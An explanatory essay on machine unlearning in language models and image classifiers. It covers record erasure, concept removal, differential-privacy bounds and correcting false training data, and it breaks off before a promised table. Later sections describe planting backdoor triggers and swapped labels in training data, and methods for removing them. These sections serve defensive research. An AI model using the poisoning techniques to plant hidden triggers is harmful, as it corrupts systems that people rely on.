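# Forgetting Facts and Correcting Beliefs: Whether Machine Unlearning Needs Different Goals

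## What machine unlearning is and why it was invented

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove certain knowledge or behaviour, or the effect of certain data. Research under that name began in 2015 with small systems such as spam filters and malware detectors. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, which includes home addresses, pirated novels and false medical claims.

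The term "machine unlearning" covers at least two tasks: erasing particular records, such as a person's details or a copyrighted text, and correcting something false that the model learned. Researchers often use the same methods and tests for both, though it is not obvious that they should.

### Why nobody can simply delete the data

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the model a small batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (this measure is the loss), works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all of them a tiny step in that direction:

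w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here w is the weights, ℓ is the loss on the batch, ∇ℓ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, a small constant. Training repeats this update on one batch after another, through trillions of words. Further training on example conversations turns the text predictor into an assistant.

Each page in this procedure shifts a great many weights slightly, and later pages shift the same weights again, so no page is stored in any one place. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why this process is so hard to reverse. There is no efficient way to measure how a single example changed the weights of a deep network. The batches come in random order, and the same data can produce many different, equally good models. The most serious difficulty is that training is incremental. Once a page has changed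 the weights, every later page acts on a slightly different model, so subtracting the original change would leave its effects on later updates in place.

A database has none of these problems, because each row sits at a known location and the other rows do not depend on it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can treat the training data like a database, but not the model. The obvious remedy is therefore to delete the page from the data and train a new model from scratch. This new model, the retrained reference, was never trained on the page, and researchers often call this approach the "gold standard".

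Retraining is also very expensive because it throws away all the earlier work, and Bogen and colleagues note that thousands of people might each ask for a deletion. Liu (2024) suggests in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that a developer could save up the requests and honour them together at the next scheduled retraining. Somebody would still have to find the material, and Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads).

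### Where the idea came from

The legal push for machine unlearning came from a case about a search engine. In 2010 a Mr González complained to the Spanish data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices of an auction connected with debt recovery. On 13 May 2014 the EU's highest court held that a search engine must, on request, remove such links from the results for a person's name, unless the public has a stronger claim to see them, for example because of the person's role in public life (Margoni, 2014, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). This became known as the right to be forgotten. The EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), then included a right to have personal data erased.

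Removing a link from a search index is easy, but removing data is harder once a model has learned from it. In 2015, Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, named this problem "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned about privacy, attackers who slip doctored examples into a security system's training data, and errors in data. In one example of such an error, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on the lab member's phone even after he deleted the search from his history.

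Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends only on a few running totals. A simple malware detector, for instance, uses counts of how many malicious and how many harmless programs in its training data have a certain feature. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the model. Retraining one such detector took more than a day, while the subtraction took less than a second. They judged success by how often the altered system gave the same answers as a retrained one.

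The method works well when the totals are fixed in advance. But in a deep neural network, what the algorithm computes at each step depends on the weights from the previous step, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that no efficient version of the method exists for such models.

Meanwhile, researchers began using the word "unlearning" more broadly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have since tried to make models "unlearn" toxic language, knowledge useful for building weapons, hidden triggers planted by attackers, and the styles of particular artists. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model. According to Liu, the approach was to have another model, GPT-4, write plausible alternative text, in which Mr. Potter might study baking instead of magic, and then train on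 that text. Later analysis found traces of the books still in the model, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026).

Liu sorts the motives for unlearning into two groups. "Access revocation" treats data as borrowed, so its owner can ask for it back. "Model correction & editing" covers cases where the developer wants to fix something undesirable the model learned. Liu thinks correction can use weaker guarantees, since it is usually desired rather than legally required.

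By 2026 specialists were using the word in opposite senses. Triantafillou and colleagues want to keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, and to call the removal of specific examples "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term, want to keep it for the removal of specific examples and nothing else. Neutral names avoid the tangle:

- **Record erasure** removes the influence of specified training examples and nothing more.
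- **Concept removal** takes out everything the model learned about a topic or behaviour, given only some examples of it.
- **Belief correction** replaces a false or distorted view with an accurate one, including what follows from it.

"Belief" here means a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true. Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed.

### How the methods work

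The most reliable methods require preparation before training starts. Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, they retrain only the model whose shard held it, and saved checkpoints shorten that retraining. On a simple shopping dataset, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the speedup was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, although starting from an already trained model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

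*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied separable training to language models with up to 37 billion weights. Each data owner trains a module alongside a frozen public model, and removing the module removes everything its data contributed. This guarantee covers only whole datasets that were set apart before training, so it doesn't apply to a single page in the public model's training data.

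Other methods start from a finished model. In **gradient ascent**, the developer collects a forget set, the examples to be removed, and runs the training step with the sign flipped (w ← w + η∇ℓ), so the model gets worse at predicting them. The rule has no natural stopping point, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can damage the model's writing in general. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on the retain set, which is the rest of the training data, or on a sample of it.

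**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent whose updates weaken as the model becomes less likely to give the answers in the forget set. It treats those answers as ones the model should disprefer, and compares their current probability with the one the original model gave them. On TOFU, a benchmark built from facts about made-up authors, Xu and colleagues report that versions of NPO gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general usefulness than gradient ascent. Putting more weight on the retain set improved both forgetting and usefulness at first, but past a certain point it made forgetting worse.

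**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline or answer "I don't know" when a question involves the forbidden material. It is the clearest example of suppression, where the model stops producing some content but may still have the knowledge in its weights. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a useful way to enforce a policy, but not as removal.

**Model editing** changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. A good edit must still work when the question is reworded and must leave unrelated facts unchanged.

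In **synthetic document finetuning**, the developer has a language model write many documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and forum posts, that all take some claim for granted. The developer then trains the target model further on these documents. This does not directly remove anything the model already learned, but the developer hopes that the new material will outweigh the old and that the model will reason with the claim as well as repeat it.

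### One model, three requests

Suppose a company has trained a language model, and somewhere in its training data were:

- (a) one page with a private woman's home address;
- (b) a chapter of a novel, copied on many sites;
- (c) 1,000 articles claiming that a vitamin cures a disease.

The woman, the novelist and a doctor each write to the company and ask it to make the model forget.

The woman wants the page to leave no trace. Retraining the model without it would come very close, because if no other page has the address, the new model could produce it only by a lucky guess. Refusal training would work less well, because someone may find a way around the refusal. Editing in a false address would be worse, since it could send strangers to another person's home. The company also can't safely tell the chatbot, in its hidden instructions, to keep the address secret. Liu observes that in cases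 like this the operator would have to describe the secret accurately in those instructions, and that the model might then leak it.

Deleting one copy of the chapter and retraining achieves almost nothing for the novelist, because the new model learns the chapter from the other copies. Yoon and colleagues would count that as a correct result for record erasure, since the model is drawing on data that nobody put in the forget set. The novelist wants every copy gone, so somebody has to decide whether a long quotation in a review or a fan's retelling counts as a copy. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures leaves people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything red and blue makes the model lose far more than anyone intended. The novelist may also not mind if the model can say how the story ends, as long as it doesn't recite the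 chapter, in which case suppression might be enough for him.

The doctor's instruction to forget the claim is probably the wrong one. If the company removes the 1,000 articles and retrains, the new model can still give a patient the wrong answer, even though it was never trained on the claim. Retraining may be enough if the remaining data include good clinical trials. If those data are mostly general enthusiasm for vitamins, the model may infer that this one works too. The patient needs to hear that the vitamin does not cure the disease and is no reason to stop taking a prescribed drug. A model that represents the claim as false may well be better able to give that advice than one with no trace of it.

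There is a decent case that these requests share one goal and differ only in their targets. Each picks out some training data and has a retrained reference, and perhaps they differ only in which documents belong in the forget set. The 2015 proposal took roughly this view, with a single procedure for privacy, sabotage and error. But Cao and Yang stated explicitly that their measure of completeness ignores whether the answers are right, so a wrong answer is not penalized if the retrained system gives the same one. That measure suits the woman, who objects to what went into the model, but it is much less clear that it suits the patient, who only wants to know about the vitamin.

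## Erasing a record and removing a concept: two standards of success

The woman who wants her home address out of the model needs a way to tell whether the company has succeeded. To test record erasure, researchers compare the altered model with the retrained reference, a model trained without her page. To test concept removal, they compare it with a model trained without any examples of the concept, so the same altered model can pass one test and fail the other.

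### The exact definition of record erasure

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, gave a widely used definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues restate in a simpler form. An unlearning method succeeds if two inequalities hold for every set T of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] + δ

The symbols have these meanings:

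- D is the training data, S is the forget set, and D∖S is the retain set.
- A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained reference.
- U is the unlearning method. It takes the original model, the forget set and the data, and returns an altered model.
- T works like a yes/no test that someone could run on a model. It contains all the models that pass.
- ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio. At ε = 0 the multiplier e^ε is 1, so it allows no difference.
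- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare events.

If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce the same models with the same probabilities. Researchers call this exact unlearning.

Some invented numbers show how the condition works. Let T be all the models that complete the woman's name and "lives at" with her address. Other pages mention her street, so 5% of retrained models guess the address correctly. The company chooses ε = 0.1, which makes e^ε about 1.105, and δ = 0.01. The first inequality limits the unlearned model's probability of giving the address to at most 1.105 × 0.05 + 0.01, or about 6.5%. The second requires a probability of at least (0.05 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 3.6%. The original model gives the address 90% of the time, so it fails the condition.

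A model that always refuses fails too, because 0% is below 3.6%. The condition limits every trace of the page, and a refusal that retraining would not have produced is a trace, since it is a sign that the company once had something to hide. This result may still seem perverse, because the woman would be delighted with a model that never gave her address.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a way of training models or publishing statistics so that the result barely depends on whether any one record was in the data. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) cite a formula from that field showing that an attacker choosing between two equally likely possibilities can be right with probability at most (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1). The same limit applies to someone guessing whether a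 model came from unlearning or from retraining. With the company's numbers, the limit is about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. At ε = 10 it is above 99%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing in the worst case. Readers therefore need the value of ε to judge a claim that a method achieves "(ε, δ)-unlearning".

Neel and colleagues could prove their bounds because they worked with convex models, whose loss is shaped like a bowl. Their basic method starts from the existing model, runs a few training steps on the remaining data, and adds random noise to the weights. When the loss has a single lowest point, this method and full retraining both end close to it, and the noise hides the small difference between the two resulting models.

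The loss of a deep network has no such simple shape. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) reports that the only known exact methods for neural networks involve retraining all or part of the system. Many faster methods exist, but in general nobody knows their ε and δ.

Neel and colleagues warn that even a proved unlearning guarantee does not protect against someone who sees the model both before and after a deletion. That person can compare the two versions and may learn something about the deleted record. Their own algorithms limit this leak because the published models also satisfy differential privacy.

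### Why the comparison is between distributions of models

Training is partly random, so retraining twice on identical data would give two slightly different models. The retrained reference is therefore a range of possible models, some more likely than others (a distribution). An unlearning method also produces a distribution, and the definition compares the two.

A weaker criterion requires only that retraining could have produced the unlearned model. Neel and colleagues attribute this criterion to the sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues. If five of 100 retrained models happened to guess the woman's address, an unlearning method that always returned one of those five would meet the criterion but reveal her address every time. Detecting this failure requires comparing the probabilities of such models under unlearning and retraining.

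Randomness also makes the standard hard to check. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how single documents affect a language model. Comparing two training runs that differed in one document was too noisy, so they trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text and averaged over them. When they ranked documents by how much the models had memorized them, the rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely only once each group had about 96 models. Training that many copies of a frontier model to check one deletion would be impractical.

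### How much a single example matters

An erasure method has more to undo when the forget set changed the model a lot. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure this for a single example. His memorization score is the probability that a model reproduces an example's label when the example was in the training data, minus the probability that it does so when the example was left out:

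mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D without i]

Here xᵢ is the input, such as the woman's name, yᵢ is the answer in the training data, such as her address, and f is a model drawn from the distribution that training produces. The answer yᵢ need not be true, so for a vitamin article, a model "succeeds" when it reproduces the false claim. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

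The cross-influence score measures how much training on one example affects the model's accuracy on another. In the version Triantafillou and colleagues use, it is the probability that the model gets example j right when example i was in the training data, minus the same probability when i was left out. Kulynych and colleagues, who introduced the term, replace i with a random record instead of leaving it out.

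The table works out both scores for the woman's page and for one of the 1,000 vitamin articles, again with invented probabilities.

| Example left out | Tested on | Probability with it | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address page | The same page | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 (memorization) |
| Address page | A page about a stranger | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 (cross-influence) |
| One vitamin article | The same article | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.001 (memorization) |
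| One vitamin article | Another vitamin article | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.001 (cross-influence) |

The model depends on the address page for information about the woman's home. It hardly depends on any one vitamin article, because the other 999 make the same claim. But if the company left out all 1,000, the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.10. Both scores leave out one example at a time, so they don't measure the combined effect of many examples.

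Real text behaves similarly. Among about 38,000 news articles that had at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found that those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). An article about stock options, one of many that differed only in the company's name and the figures, scored 0.036. An old report in all capital letters scored 0.65.

They also measured influence between documents. An article about a recall of turkey meat had a memorization score of 0.21 but an influence of only 0.036 on another outlet's report of the same recall. Their models were tiny by current standards, with about 112 million weights, and most of the strong influence they found was between texts that shared long passages. They suspected that models with a deeper understanding of language would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no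 wording.

Feldman argues that models memorize because data contain many rare cases. When a training algorithm has seen only one case of a kind, it can't tell whether that case is a meaningless oddity or the only sample of a small group that will turn up again. Feldman proved that, when rare cases make up enough of the data, an algorithm has to memorize both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy. A private address that appears on one page is the sort of thing a good model memorizes, which is a problem for people like the woman.

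### When erasure changes nothing

If the company has to erase one vitamin article, it can leave the model unchanged, because the probabilities 0.950 and 0.949 are already well within the limits set by ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in general, the original model already resembles the retrained one for barely memorized examples, which makes unlearning "unnecessary or trivial".

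They also used image classifiers to test what makes erasure hard. They scored each method by how closely the altered model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images matched a retrained model's. Most methods did worse when the model had memorized more of the forget set, and all did worse when the model's internal representations of the forget set and the retain set were more similar. The drop was largest for methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images, perhaps because the wrong labels spread to similar images that the developer wanted to keep.

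A model may therefore still answer the question after the record has been correctly erased. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that erasure removes only the knowledge that training on the forget set added. If the retrained model can work out an answer from other data, the unlearned model should give it too.

This can happen even with exact wording. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers looked for training documents that a small language model could continue word for word, reciting the next 25 tokens after reading the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of 1,000 such passages from the training data. They were repeating an experiment from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), whose examples include a numbered list of American presidents. Given Washington's entry and the start of Adams's, a model trained on filtered data still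 finished Adams's dates and went on to Jefferson and Madison. The facts and the format were available elsewhere, so the model could rebuild the passage. Someone who tested only whether the model could recite the list would wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed.

### Removing a whole concept

For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues change the reference model with which the unlearned model is compared. Let S_full be all training examples that show a certain concept or behaviour, and let S be those the developer has found. An unlearning method receives only S, but its result should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), a model trained without any of the examples in S_full. They leave open how to measure "indistinguishable", though the (ε, δ) condition is one option.

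A data set of simple shapes illustrates the difference between erasing a record and removing a concept. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After record erasure, the model still recognizes circles because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the forgotten star because stars are rare. After concept removal, it fails on every circle and star, including those outside the forget set.

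Now suppose the company has found 100 of the 1,000 vitamin articles. For record erasure, the reference is a model trained on the other 900, which will repeat the claim almost as confidently as before. For concept removal, the reference is a model that never saw any of the 1,000. The method has to generalize from the articles it received to the ones it did not, much as ordinary training generalizes from examples to new cases. (How well existing methods manage this with false data is a question for the next section.)

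The gap between the standards depends on the influence scores. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of record erasure:

- If the forget set has little influence on itself or on other examples, the model stays as it was.
- If it has a lot of influence on itself and little on the rest, as with the address page, the model loses those examples and nothing else.
- If it has a lot of influence on both, the model also gets worse on examples outside the forget set.

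In all three situations, concept removal should leave the model no better on the concept than one that never trained on it. The two standards coincide when the forget set S already contains every example, because S is then the same as S_full. This is true for the woman, whose address appears on one page. It becomes true for the novelist once people have agreed on what counts as a copy of the chapter and found every copy.

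If a company trains its model with differential privacy, leaving out any one record changes the probability of any outcome by no more than ε and δ allow. Erasing one record must meet the same condition, so the model satisfies it before anyone files a request. Feldman showed that even a weak form of differential privacy, which protects only the labels, caps the memorization score at e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the cap is about 0.115, so the woman's page could not have reached a score of 0.85.

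Yet the same model could have thoroughly learned the claim in the vitamin articles. The protection weakens as the number of records grows. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, erasing k records multiplies ε by k. For 1,000 articles, an ε of 0.1 becomes 100, and e^100 is a 44-digit number, too large to be a useful bound. Removing the claim would require changing the model substantially, even though erasing one article would require no change.

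This kind of training can reduce accuracy. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which a model that read house numbers in photographs was right 82.7% of the time with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. Kulynych and colleagues add that, for text from the open internet, differential privacy usually protects each document rather than each person, because one person's details can appear in many documents in different forms. If the woman's address were on 50 pages, protecting each page separately would protect her much less.

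Concept removal is harder to specify than record erasure because someone has to say what the concept is. The 100 articles could stand for "this vitamin cures this disease", "vitamins cure diseases" or "health advice in a breathless style", and each reading gives a different S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete forget set does not determine which behaviour the developer means. Developers working with large language models have often never seen the training data, and their examples may not have been in it.

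Some abilities don't come from an identifiable set of training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition, and mention edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of objects in an image. A model may learn this from almost any photograph, so there is no natural subset to leave out when training a meaningful reference model. The exact boundary of the definition is unclear. It probably covers a claim about one vitamin, but may well not cover a general habit of trusting confident prose.

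### The same word for opposite jobs

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that only deletion defined by a data set should be called machine unlearning. The developer must specify exactly which examples to remove and judge the result by its closeness to a model retrained without them. They accept measures of closeness besides ε and δ, and the comparison may be between weights or behaviours, but the reference is always the retrained model.

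They sort the other work that goes by the name into five categories, according to what its developers intend:

- **Output suppression** makes certain answers less likely. They put gradient ascent and NPO here, because lowering the probability of an answer does not in general produce the model that retraining would have.
- **Representation obfuscation** scrambles the model's internal activity on chosen topics, so that its answers become unreliable.
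- **Knowledge editing** includes model editing.
- **Behavioural refusal** is refusal training under another name.
- **Inference-time intervention** leaves the weights alone and controls the system from outside, for example with filters or hidden instructions.

The categories overlap, and Yoon and colleagues consider all of this work useful. But they object that its goals come from a policy, which cannot be derived from the training data. Somebody has to choose the policy, and reasonable people will choose differently. For example, a request to forget the novelist Stephen King might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. It is also unclear whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

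Their best argument concerns what they call derived capabilities, skills that a model gained from the forget set and can use well beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions written by a rival's model, in breach of the rival's terms. The developer's model gets better at mathematics in general, and the rival demands that the developer remove the solutions' influence. If the developer taught the model to refuse those particular problems, a test that used only those problems would show complete success, even though the model would still have its improved mathematical skill.

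Suppose the model solved 40% of unfamiliar problems before it trained on the solutions and 60% afterwards. Under this standard, if a model retrained without the solutions solves 40%, the unlearned model must also fall to about 40%. If other training data would have brought the retrained model to 60% anyway, the unlearned model should stay at 60%. Yoon and colleagues accept that correct unlearning can make a model worse at something useful. A method that kept the skill might be valuable, but it would not have removed the influence of the data.

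A derived capability is a case of high cross-influence because the solutions changed the model's answers to problems outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would agree that removing the solutions' influence includes removing that effect. The two papers hardly differ on what record erasure requires.

Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" for record erasure, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues use it for the opposite job, concept removal. Suppose the company removes the influence of the 100 articles it found, but the model still recommends the vitamin because of the other 900. Yoon and colleagues would call this successful unlearning, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call it successful untraining but failed unlearning.

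Underneath the clash of words there is a narrower disagreement. If someone had a complete list of the examples behind a concept, removing it would be an ordinary deletion under either definition. The difficulty is the usual case, in which nobody has the list. Triantafillou and colleagues treat the complete set as a real target that a method should try to reach from a sample. Yoon and colleagues would say that whoever draws the boundary of the concept is making policy. For the vitamin claim the first view seems more natural, since an article either makes the claim or doesn't, apart from some borderline cases. For "harmful behaviour" the second view looks stronger. (Whether "unlearning" should survive as an umbrella term is a separate dispute.)

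### Is the retrained model the right target?

One objection to record erasure is that the reference is too expensive for anyone to build, and outsiders often lack the data to build it. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be clear even when it is hard to reach, and that replacing it with an easier one only hides what a developer is promising. They suggest substitutes for the reference. If the forget set was added late in training, the developer can repeat only that stage or return to a checkpoint saved before it. Otherwise, a retraining study on a smaller model may help. A developer with no credible substitute should claim only that the model no longer reveals the material.

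This is a fair answer about definitions, but each stand-in for a fully retrained model introduces its own errors. An old checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned later, so a difference between the two models may have nothing to do with the forget set. A small model may memorize less than a large one. The exact standard compares distributions of models, so even one full retraining would give a company only a single sample from the distribution it needs. For large language models, claims of record erasure therefore usually rest on partial evidence, unless the developer prepared for deletion before training.

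Another objection is that the retrained model may behave badly. It can still disclose the material if copies or paraphrases remain, as with the novelist's chapter. It may also give a plausible but false answer instead of indicating that it no longer has the evidence. For example, it might give a stranger's address when asked where the woman lives.

Yoon and colleagues reply that record erasure was never meant to guarantee that a model would withhold an answer or give an accurate one. If the retrained model would invent an address, an unlearned model that does the same has met the standard. This position is consistent, but it concedes that the standard covers only part of what the woman wants. It covers removing the page's influence, but not her wish that nobody turn up at her door or at a neighbour's.

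The company can pursue both by erasing the page first and then training the model to decline questions about private addresses. This training need not weaken the erasure guarantee, for the same reason that further processing in differential privacy cannot weaken the protection if it makes no new use of the protected data. The fair comparison is then with a retrained model that has had the same refusal training, so a model that always declines no longer looks suspicious.

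The patient's problem is harder to fix with a refusal, because he would still lack the advice he needs. Both standards use a model that lacks certain data as their reference, and neither specifies what that model should believe instead. For model editing, Triantafillou and colleagues briefly suggest a different reference, the model that would have resulted from training on the correct facts from the start. For the vitamin, that might mean replacing the 1,000 articles with accurate ones and retraining. Unlike deleting a page, building this reference requires someone to know what the accurate articles would contain.

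## Undoing the effect of false training data

The doctor who complained about the vitamin wants patients to get the right answer. That gives the company two problems it didn't have with the woman's address. Nobody has a full list of the articles that make the false claim, and removing the influence of the known ones may leave the model with some other wrong answer. Researchers have mostly studied the problem of incomplete lists in small image classifiers. The main experiments on whether the right answer comes back after removal used language models, but with complete lists.

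### Scoring the model against the truth

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, set out the problem of the incomplete list. Their definitions, applied to the vitamin, are:

- The **manipulated set**, S_m, contains every training example that is wrong, whether through sabotage or by accident. Here it is all 1,000 articles.
- The **found part**, S_f, contains the manipulated examples that the developer knows about, say 100 articles.
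- The **discovery fraction**, α, is the size of the found part divided by the size of the manipulated set. Here it is 100/1,000, or 0.1.
- The **affected domain**, D_m, contains all the inputs on which the manipulated data make the model perform worse. It includes questions that appear in no training document, such as whether a particular patient may stop taking his prescribed drug.

A corrective method should raise two accuracies:

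Acc_corr = Pr[M(x) = y | x ∈ D_m]

Acc_retain = Pr[M(x) = y | x ∉ D_m]

Here M is the model after correction, x is a new input and y is the true answer. Corrected accuracy, Acc_corr, is measured on questions about the vitamin, and retained accuracy, Acc_retain, on everything else. The ceiling for each is the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the manipulated set. Goel and colleagues suggest asking how large α must be for a method to reach, for example, 90% of the ceiling for corrected accuracy.

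The definition of record erasure does not include the true answer y. Under the corrective goal, however, a model fails the patient's question if it refuses to discuss the vitamin or recommends some other useless pill. Secrecy also no longer matters, since nobody minds if an outsider can tell that the 100 articles were once in the training data. Removing false data should improve a model's accuracy, whereas removing private but accurate data usually reduces it somewhat.

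Goel and colleagues assume that the manipulated data a developer finds is a random sample of all the manipulated data. A developer could get such a sample by carefully checking a random slice of the training data. A keyword search would not produce a random sample, because a search for the vitamin's common name, for example, would miss articles that use only the chemical name. A method that generalized from the found articles might then miss the effects of the others too.

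### Why retraining is no longer the standard

When α is 1, the developer can delete the whole manipulated set and retrain, but when α is 0.1, the retrained model still learns the claim from the other 900 articles. A faster method that imitated retraining perfectly would produce a model that has also learned the claim.

A developer with a complete list of the bad data has a computational problem, because she knows which model she wants and lacks only the computing power to build it easily. If her list is partial, even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because she would still have to infer from a sample what the rest of the bad data look like. Goel and colleagues call this the statistical side of the problem.

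She might, for instance, train a detector on the examples she has found, use it to find the others, and then retrain. Whether this works depends on how many examples she has, how many numbers describe each one, and how complicated the difference is between bad examples and good ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the developer has 500 bad pictures, each described by 3,072 numbers, and an attacker would want the tampering to be invisible. They cite results in learning theory which suggest that detection may be impossible in such conditions. The vitamin articles are probably an easier case because their claim is explicit, so another language model could read through the data and flag them. A slant spread across thousands of articles, none of which contains a false sentence, would be much harder to find.

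### Backdoors and swapped labels

Goel and colleagues tested retraining and four faster methods on two kinds of bad data. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

For the **backdoor**, they turned a small patch white in the bottom-right corner of some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. A model trained on these pictures puts almost any picture with the patch into that class. For the **swapped labels**, they exchanged the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (with CIFAR-100 they used maple and oak trees). This imitates a distorted concept on a small scale, because it blurs the model's whole distinction between cats and dogs rather than tying the mistake to a single feature. They manipulated 1% of the training data in each test except the cats and dogs, where they needed 10% to see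 a clear effect.

Retraining without the manipulated data that had been found had no effect on the backdoor when α was below 0.8, and even at 0.8 it was not enough to remove it. On CIFAR-10, 100 of the 500 pictures with the patch then remained among more than 49,000 others, and they kept the backdoor working. For the swapped labels, by contrast, retraining worked steadily better as α rose.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the difference to how regular the bad data are. Backdoor images all share one pattern, so a few leftover examples are enough for the model to relearn it. Randomly wrong labels have no pattern, so each leftover example harms the model's output only on that example. Swapped classes fall between these two cases.

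The amount of contrary evidence probably matters too. No correctly labelled picture has the white patch, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule the attacker planted. The cat data contain plenty of contrary evidence, but at first half of the 5,000 cats are labelled "dog", so the labels are useless for telling the two apart. Once the developer has removed half of the mislabelled cats, 2,500 of the remaining 3,750 are labelled correctly, and the model can learn from the majority. Partial deletion might likewise help the patient if the training data also contain many sound articles about this vitamin. If the 1,000 false articles are almost the only ones that mention it, partial deletion may achieve nothing until nearly all of them are gone.

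Of the faster methods, only Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when given a small part of the bad data. SSD shrinks the weights that affect the loss on the found examples unusually strongly relative to the loss on the remaining data. With α at 0.1 (50 pictures on CIFAR-10), it restored the corrected accuracy. But accuracy on other pictures fell from 90.52% by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100.

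SSD gave no improvement on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends mostly on a few weights, while a confusion between two classes is spread over many. The measurements were consistent with this. In the model with the backdoor, a few weights had ratios as high as about 800, whereas in the model with swapped labels none reached 200. If false beliefs in a language model resemble the confused classes more than the backdoor, finding and shrinking a few weights won't correct them.

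SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original answers on the found examples, did poorly on the CIFAR backdoors but did well at low α in a test on medical images. In that test, the model had to classify scans of lymph node tissue by whether they showed cancer that had spread. With only two possible answers, moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one. Questions put to a language model, such as a patient's question about a vitamin, usually have many possible wrong answers, so moving away from one rarely leads to the right one.

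### Later methods for partly found data

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined SSD for backdoors and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method still depended on the backdoor occupying a small part of the network. It ruined the model when Schoepf and colleagues later tried it on less regular errors.

Their own method, REM, accepts that the remaining data contain undiscovered errors and tries to give those errors somewhere harmless to go. It has four steps:

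1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Use NPO on the found examples to remove the error from the original network. This step uses none of the remaining data, so it can't bring the error back, but it does damage the model.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data. Every example passes through the original network and also through some of the new neurons. The found examples all share one route through the new neurons, which becomes a channel for the error. Meanwhile NPO continues to keep the error out of the original network.
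4. Discard the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on three kinds of error (a backdoor, swapped classes and random wrong labels) with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The table averages the results over all three and over ten values of α from 0.1 to 1. The middle column shows the share of corrupted pictures, found or not, that the model labeled correctly.

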